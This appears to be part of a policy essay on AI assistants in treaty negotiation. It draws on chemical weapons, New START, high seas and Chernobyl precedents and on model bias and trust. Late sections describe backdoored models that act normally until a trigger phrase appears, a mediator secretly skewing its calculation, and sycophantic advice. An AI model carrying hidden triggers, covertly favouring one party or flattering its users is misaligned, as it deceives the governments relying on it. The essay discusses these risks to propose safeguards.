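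The final stage of negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention was quick. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum negotiating the treaty, aimed to finish in 1992 and on 21 January appointed the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner to chair the talks. He released a complete text five months later. In the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), he wrote that on the vast majority of matters he had only recorded what the negotiators had already agreed or nearly agreed. He wrote his own compromises for the rest, mainly on four issues, including some details of surprise inspections and the control of chemical exports.

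Von Wagner thought a real sense of urgency had existed only since 1991. The dispute over tear gas and similar agents supports this view. Police forces use them, but several governments feared that armies would develop them into a new kind of chemical weapon. The wording stayed in brackets for years. In the last week of negotiations, the negotiators came close to agreement by banning these agents "as a method of warfare" while still allowing police to use them. An assistant could have suggested that wording in 1985, but governments probably had little reason to accept it until they believed a treaty was imminent.

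Only the Russian government had the facts needed to solve another late problem. In February 1992 it announced that it would struggle to destroy its chemical weapons within the planned ten years. Von Wagner sent Moscow a list of questions, but the answers had not arrived when he wrote his note. The drafters therefore let states destroy their weapons slowly at first and faster later, and allowed an extension only under strict conditions. Von Wagner admitted that they had set the intermediate targets knowing too little about Russia's difficulties. An assistant could have compared hundreds of destruction schedules, but it would have needed those answers too.

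On 7 August von Wagner made the final changes to the text. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the chief American negotiator then called on all 39 member states to accept it, which they could only take or leave as a whole. Countries signed the convention in January 1993. It needed 65 ratifications and took effect in April 1997.

### New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev wanted a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before the old one, START, expired in December 2009. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, says in Stanford FSI's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal* that such treaties usually take years and that she had only from April to December. The presidents signed New START in April 2010, four months after START expired.

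Technical work took up much of that year. According to NTI's *Rose Gottemoeller on her new book, Negotiating the New START Treaty*, the White House had not understood how long and detailed the inspection rules would be. A senior official asked Gottemoeller why she couldn't just "get it done".

Other delays came from decisions the negotiators could not make themselves. The two sides disagreed over telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Collina reports in *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* that Obama's national security adviser and his top military officer flew to Moscow in mid-January to work through this and other verification problems. The presidents approved a deal in principle on 27 January, and Gottemoeller went back to Geneva to help turn it into treaty language.

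That took another ten weeks. In early March the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is Missile Defense again an Issue Re* (2010) gave four likely reasons for the wait: writing the text and its annexes, unfinished verification details, Moscow's lack of urgency, and missile defence. The Spokesman-Review (2010) reported that Obama had just failed to settle the missile defence dispute in a phone call with Medvedev.

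An assistant could have sped up only part of the negotiation over deployed missiles and bombers. The United States wanted a limit of about 800 and Russia about 550, and they settled on 700. Any program could have proposed 700 in the first week, but each government still had to work out whether its forces could fit under that limit, and the Pentagon was reviewing its nuclear forces at the same time.

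Ratification took almost as long as the talks. The Senate received the treaty in May 2010, and its committees held 18 hearings and asked nearly 1,000 written questions before the Foreign Relations Committee approved it 14 to 4 in September (Gottemoeller and Miller, 2010, *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution*). The full Senate approved it in December, and it took effect in February 2011. The delay mattered because American inspectors had lost their access to Russian nuclear bases when START expired.

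### The high seas treaty

The 2023 treaty to protect marine life outside national waters followed "nearly two decades of negotiations" (Mishra, 2025, *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*). About half of that time passed before anyone began writing the treaty. A working group met roughly nine times between 2006 and 2015 to study whether the world needed one, according to the ocean conservation site Speak Up For Blue (2026). A preparatory committee then outlined the contents in 2016 and 2017.

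According to the marine conservation group OceanCare, the United Nations planned four negotiating sessions from 2018 to the first half of 2020. The pandemic delayed the fourth until March 2022, and delegates needed a fifth session and then a resumed one before they agreed on a text in March 2023. Governments formally adopted it that June, after lawyers and translators checked it in the UN's six official languages.

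Each session lasted about two weeks, so the delegates spent only about 12 weeks of the four and a half years negotiating in person. An assistant could have been very useful in the long gaps between sessions, asking each government about possible compromises and giving the delegates a better draft for the next session.

Palau was the first to ratify the BBNJ Agreement, in January 2024, and the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. The treaty's rules then required a 120-day wait before the agreement could take effect.

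### A rough estimate

The figures below are estimates based on these dates, because nobody kept a log of what the negotiators were waiting for and different kinds of work overlapped. Bargaining that needed a decision at home counts as waiting for instructions.

| | Chemical weapons, 1984–97 | New START, 2009–11 | High seas, 2006–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and technical work | 3 years | 8 months | 4 years |
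| Waiting for instructions from capitals | 1 year | 4 months | 2 years |
| Waiting for political change | 5 years | None | 9 years |
| Pandemic | None | None | 2 years |
| Ratification | 4 years | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Total | 13 years | 22 months | 19.5 years |

If an assistant had halved the drafting and technical work, and had cut the wait for instructions by a quarter by sending ministries clearer questions and comparisons of the options, it would have saved 21 months on chemical weapons (about 13% of the total time), five months on New START (about 23%) and two and a half years on the high seas treaty (about 13%). Both fractions are guesses.

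Even these figures may be too high for the two slower treaties. If the drafters had finished the chemical weapons text in 1987, it would probably have waited for the superpowers until 1991. The saving is more believable for New START, because both presidents already wanted the treaty and unfinished text was helping to delay the signature. Five months matter in AI because, at the doubling rate above, the length of the tasks the best models can handle would more than double in that time.

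A treaty between the United States and China, like New START, would have only two parties. But the New START negotiators were able to adapt inspection procedures that the United States and Russia had used for 15 years, while nobody has tried most of the checks proposed for data centres. An assistant could draft an inspection protocol in a day, but engineers might then need a year or more to find out whether it worked.

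### Drafts ready for a crisis

Drafting delays a treaty only if it happens after governments have decided they want one, and much of it could happen earlier. This happened almost by accident in the chemical weapons talks, where the rolling text was nearly complete when a treaty became urgent.

The best example of governments using prepared text after a disaster comes from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while radioactive fallout was spreading across Europe. Five months later, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention that requires states to report such accidents and another on emergency aid. The reporting convention took effect on 27 October.

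The drafters of the new convention worked from guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to write, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The guidelines were not binding, and they had not made Moscow report Chernobyl promptly. The agency's director, Hans Blix, remarked that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation." But governments had a text they could turn into an obligation as soon as they wanted one.

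| Stage in 1986 | Length |
|---|---|
| From the accident to the IAEA board's decision to call a meeting of experts | 25 days |
| From the decision to the start of the meeting | 61 days |
| Meeting of experts from 62 states, which produced both texts | 25 days |
| From the end of the meeting to adoption | 42 days |

The dates come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) and press reports. The experts' meeting took only about a sixth of the time, but the IAEA's record of the negotiations also contains working drafts, which were presumably written in the two months before the experts met. With better preparation, the experts could perhaps have met in June.

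The convention's final clauses also helped it take effect quickly. It needed the consent of only three states, compared with 65 ratifications for the chemical weapons treaty and 60 for the high seas treaty, and a state could consent by signing alone. A state that needed approval at home could declare that it would apply the terms provisionally while it waited. Blix told the UN General Assembly that by November the Soviet Union had already reported an accident on one of its nuclear submarines (*Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting*, 1986).

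Similar preparation for AI could begin with the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. They did not make clear which incidents it would cover, so an assistant could keep several versions of the reporting rules ready, along with drafts of stricter measures, such as a temporary pause on large training runs. It could also revise the drafts every few months, because a pause that defined "large" by the standards of 2025 would be of little use after an accident in 2028. Human drafters rarely have time to make such revisions for a treaty nobody has asked for.

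Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent mostly for the reporting rules. Reporting an accident causes a state some embarrassment, but it benefits from its neighbours' reports. A limit on training would require each government to give up something it values, and having a good draft ready would not change that. A disaster might, but only if both governments drew the same lesson from it.

### Can a treaty be finished too quickly?

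Negotiating faster could produce terms that governments cannot ratify. Diplomats use the months of negotiation to find out what their legislatures and armed forces will accept, so a government that signs a text within weeks may discover their objections only afterwards.

The cases here don't show that fast treaties fail more often. The Chernobyl reporting convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. SALT II took about seven years to negotiate, and the US Senate never voted on it. In August 1992, sources in Geneva thought China and Pakistan might refuse to sign the chemical weapons text because they feared intrusive inspections of their chemical industries. Both countries signed in January 1993 and ratified in 1997. However, all three faster efforts succeeded, and a fair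 test would include hurried treaties that people have since forgotten.

The Chernobyl convention also shows that haste can weaken a treaty. States have to report a civilian accident only if the radiation is likely to cross a border and could matter for another country's safety, and they can ask other governments to keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred this and other proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". The negotiators kept the treaty easy to ratify by asking little of the states that joined. A hurried AI agreement might similarly require states to report an escaped AI agent only once it had damaged another country's systems.

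Stronger terms need more support at home, and governments can build some of it before a crisis. American officials briefed senators throughout the New START talks and afterwards. An assistant could help officials start such briefings earlier by finding the clauses in a prepared draft that a legislature or defence ministry would probably oppose, and drafting answers to the questions senators would ask. Senators would still need time to decide whether to believe the answers. After an incident, the two governments could apply the reporting rules provisionally and give their legislatures longer to examine a limit on training.

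Both sides would also be more likely to use a draft that they had helped to write. Moscow immediately dismissed the American chemical weapons draft in April 1984 and did not accept inspections on demand until August 1987. Yet in September 1986 it signed a reporting convention based on guidelines it had helped to write. The subjects were very different, so authorship explains at most part of the contrast, but inviting Chinese experts to work on the drafts from the start would take little effort.

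## Would governments trust such an assistant, and how could it do harm?

Chinese experts who helped to write a draft would still want to know who built the software that compared its clauses. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. Beijing could suspect that an American model was biased towards American terms, passed on what negotiators told it or contained hidden instructions, and Washington could suspect the same of a Chinese one.

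These suspicions have a precedent. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and rigged machines so that they could read the customers' messages.

A biased mediator would be hard to detect. Suppose X and Y have agreed on Nash's rule, which selects the 75–70 package. A mediator that secretly counted X's gain twice when multiplying the gains would select the 90–60 package instead (35 × 35 × 5 is 6,125, while 20 × 20 × 15 is 6,000). That package is efficient and gives both sides more than their walk-away values, so the result itself would not reveal the bias. Y could check the calculation only by seeing X's confidential scores.

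### Who would run it?

| Arrangement | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each state runs its own delegate | Neither has to share secrets or trust the other's model | Nobody sees both sides' priorities, and most states need a foreign supplier |
| A third country or international body hosts a shared mediator | Neither rival controls the computers | Spies could target the host, and the model still comes from somewhere |
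| Both states inspect open code and weights | Each can test the model and run its own copy | Hidden behaviour that no test happens to trigger |

The first arrangement is easiest for the United States and China, which both have strong models of their own. Most other governments would have to rent one. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that share a supplier could make the same mistake at once.

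International bodies have some experience hosting such tools. During Libya's peace process in late 2020, the United Nations used the Remesh platform to gather the views of thousands of citizens, according to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*. Those citizens wanted the negotiators to hear their opinions, but a mediator for AI limits would hold secrets that many intelligence services would try to steal, namely the walk-away values of two nuclear powers.

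Open inspection works better for code than for a model's weights (its parameters), because engineers can read code line by line but only partly understand what the weights do. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a chosen phrase appears, and testers who don't guess the phrase may never notice the hidden behavior.

The two governments could avoid some of this problem by sharing less. An ordinary program, short enough for both sides to read, could search the packages. Each state would use its own model to work out its scores and check the treaty text. The shared program could still leak, and either state could still give it false information, but neither would have to trust the other's language model.

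### Do models favour particular countries?

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Changing the countries named in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia.

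The researchers also asked the models whether countries should join, keep or enforce an agreement. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time, but generally less often to China, Russia and India than to the United States and Britain. The pattern was largely the same when the researchers used only scenarios that applied to all five. There is no agreed right answer to compare the advice with, and the models date from 2024.

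The 2026 version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. That group then included two Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen2) and two American ones (Gemini and Llama). Yet CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published before the May summit in Beijing, warned mainly about Chinese models. It cited a follow-up study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis answers. In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, by researchers from the same two organisations, no model did so in more than 1.9%. The two studies may differ because they used different models or questions.

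The commentary proposes that Washington and Beijing adopt common tests, which would not require them to share weights, code or military secrets. That is a sensible start, especially if Chinese researchers help write the questions.

Newer studies suggest that a model's nationality is a poor guide to its bias. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. When the user wanted only to weaken the other party, the odds of a refusal were about 17% lower if that party was on the American side than if it was on the Chinese side. The difference in refusal rates was small, at most 1.7 percentage points, and models from both countries were biased in the same direction.

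*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a much larger bias that mostly favoured the United States. Four models rated two policies from 0 to 100, and only the name of the government supporting each policy changed. One policy was a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents, which resembles the channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up.

| Model | Points lost with Chinese instead of American support, score only | Points lost when the model also had to explain its score |
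|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 |

The exact figures are uncertain because each combination of policy and government was run only ten times. But a mediator with this bias would rate a reporting rule lower because Beijing had proposed it. Asking the models for their reasons, a common way to check a model's judgement, made DeepSeek's bias appear and Gemini's shrink. Removing the countries' names might help more, although a model could still tell who had proposed relaxing chip exports.

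China may not be able to rely on its own models either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people who answered the same surveys on values. All 20 models answered more like Americans than Chinese people, and writing to them in Chinese made only a slight difference. A government's aims differ from its citizens' values, but a Chinese AI delegate could still fill gaps in its instructions with American assumptions.

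One possible safeguard is to run an American and a Chinese model side by side and trust what they agree on, but this would miss any bias they share. A better test would be to give the mediator the same invented dispute twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time, and check that its proposed terms swap too.

### Advice that flatters its user

A delegate may also be biased towards the officials it works for. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a personal conflict with help from an AI model. Those who had a flattering model were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing in a live one. The flattering model also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Fortune (2026) reported that all 11 leading systems in the published study flattered users to some degree.

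Flattery is harder to see in legal advice. Models tested in *DLawBench* (2026) tended to accept a client's account of a dispute and then use their knowledge of the law to support it. An AI delegate could likewise accept a defence ministry's belief that the other side is bluffing, and write a persuasive case for refusing a good deal.

Officials can reduce flattery by rephrasing their statements as questions. A working paper from the UK AI Security Institute found that this makes models flatter users less, according to the Associated Press (2026). "Would Y accept 60 points?" is therefore a better prompt than "Y will accept 60 points."

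People may also rely on AI advice less than these results suggest. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's choices when real rewards were at stake. A minister's position is different, because staff who used the model may have removed alternatives before the minister sees the options.

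### What foreign ministries are doing

Diplomats already use AI to prepare for talks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an assistant that searches his speeches and other records. "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability," he said, Mint reports. He also told the UN Security Council that diplomacy has long assumed a human on the other side of the table, Raja Mohan writes in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*.

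The US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour event in autumn 2025 at which American diplomats built ten training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Germany has set up data laboratories in its federal ministries, and Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* reports that speakers presented uses including support for negotiators at UN climate talks.

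Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for economic cooperation, described something closer to a delegate in November 2026, when he said that one could ask an AI system to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more. The Russian news site APN (2026) remarked that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently talked about his conversations with Grok, which is American. An envoy who typed his government's aims into Grok would be disclosing them to an American company.

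These statements describe habits and principles more than formal rules, and in all of them humans still do the bargaining.

### How better bargaining could do harm

Forethought accepts that people could abuse coordination tools, but argues that somebody will build them anyway, that the world may need them to handle advanced AI safely, and that some forms are safer than others. It thinks open group discussions and widely available software for finding weaknesses in rules are unlikely to do much damage. It considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

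For treaties, the safer forms may not arrive first. Dmitriev's second question was about getting more for Russia, and a delegate can help with that today, without any mediator. Suppose Y's delegate thinks that X's walk-away value is 55. Y could drop the 75–70 package and demand terms that leave X just above 55 and give Y almost 82. If the estimate is right and X gives in, Y gains about 12 points. If X's value is really 65, X refuses and Y falls back to 55. On average, the gamble beats the package if Y is more than about 56% sure of the estimate, so a delegate that is good at estimating walk-away values makes hard bargaining more attractive. Even when the gamble succeeds, the two states' combined points fall from 145 to about 137. The delegate's job is to please its own side, whereas Forethought would train the mediator to look for fair outcomes.

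Secret talks also make it easier for a few parties to collude against everyone else. Forethought's examples include AI companies working together against the public, and a small group plotting a coup. In an AI treaty, Washington and Beijing could agree on limits that stopped other countries from building advanced models while exempting their own. The mediator would rate this deal as efficient because it counts only the benefits to the parties in the talks. Openness, which Forethought prefers, doesn't solve this because confidentiality is the main reason to use a mediator. The two governments could, however, have the mediator estimate how each draft would affect absent countries, and publish those estimates with the treaty.

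Another danger is that states will make binding threats before talks begin. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers AI agents that can prove to each other that they have committed to a rule. For example, an agent might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise to refusing less than half. If X's delegate proved that it would reject anything below 90, Y would do best to accept 60. Y might therefore rush to commit first to rejecting anything below 80. If both made these commitments before learning of the other's, no package would satisfy them both and each would get only 55.

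DiGiovanni mentions commitments that allow renegotiation when demands clash. These need careful design, because if two clashing demands always led to the 75–70 package, X would risk nothing by demanding 90. His model also assumes that commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information. Neither assumption holds for governments now. An assistant with no power to decide makes such threats less believable, because ministers can overrule it. That protection would disappear if a government let its delegate sign agreements or trigger sanctions automatically.

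AI assistance could help or hurt weaker states. Raja Mohan suggests that five diplomats with their own national AI system could match the analysis and drafting of a 50-person mission. Project Syndicate's *How AI Can Even the Climate Playing Field* argues that AI could show negotiators from low-income countries, during talks, how a draft would affect their laws and interests. But Forethought expects expensive tools to help the wealthy first by default, and a large delegation would have more staff to check and use what its AI produced.

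Funding can solve part of this problem. A treaty's secretariat could give every delegation the same software and computing power, which fits Forethought's call for public or charitable funding. But the supplier would still decide which requests its model refuses. Average refusal rates in *PowerBench* ranged from about 1% to 35%, and models refused more often when the user was an AI agent. A small state could discover halfway through the talks that its AI assistant would not help it challenge a larger state.

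Finally, leaders might accept terms they don't understand. Forethought's software for testing rules could find loopholes, and publishing a draft would let outsiders look for them too, but neither ensures that the person signing knows what the clauses require. The risk may grow if AI takes over the briefs and reports that junior diplomats now write, because that work teaches them how agreements fit together. Pozniak and Sania want an accountable human to take back responsibility at each stage of the work. For a treaty, a government could require its negotiators to explain every major obligation to ministers without the assistant, and have a second team with a different model argue against signing. Both checks would take some of the time the assistant had saved.
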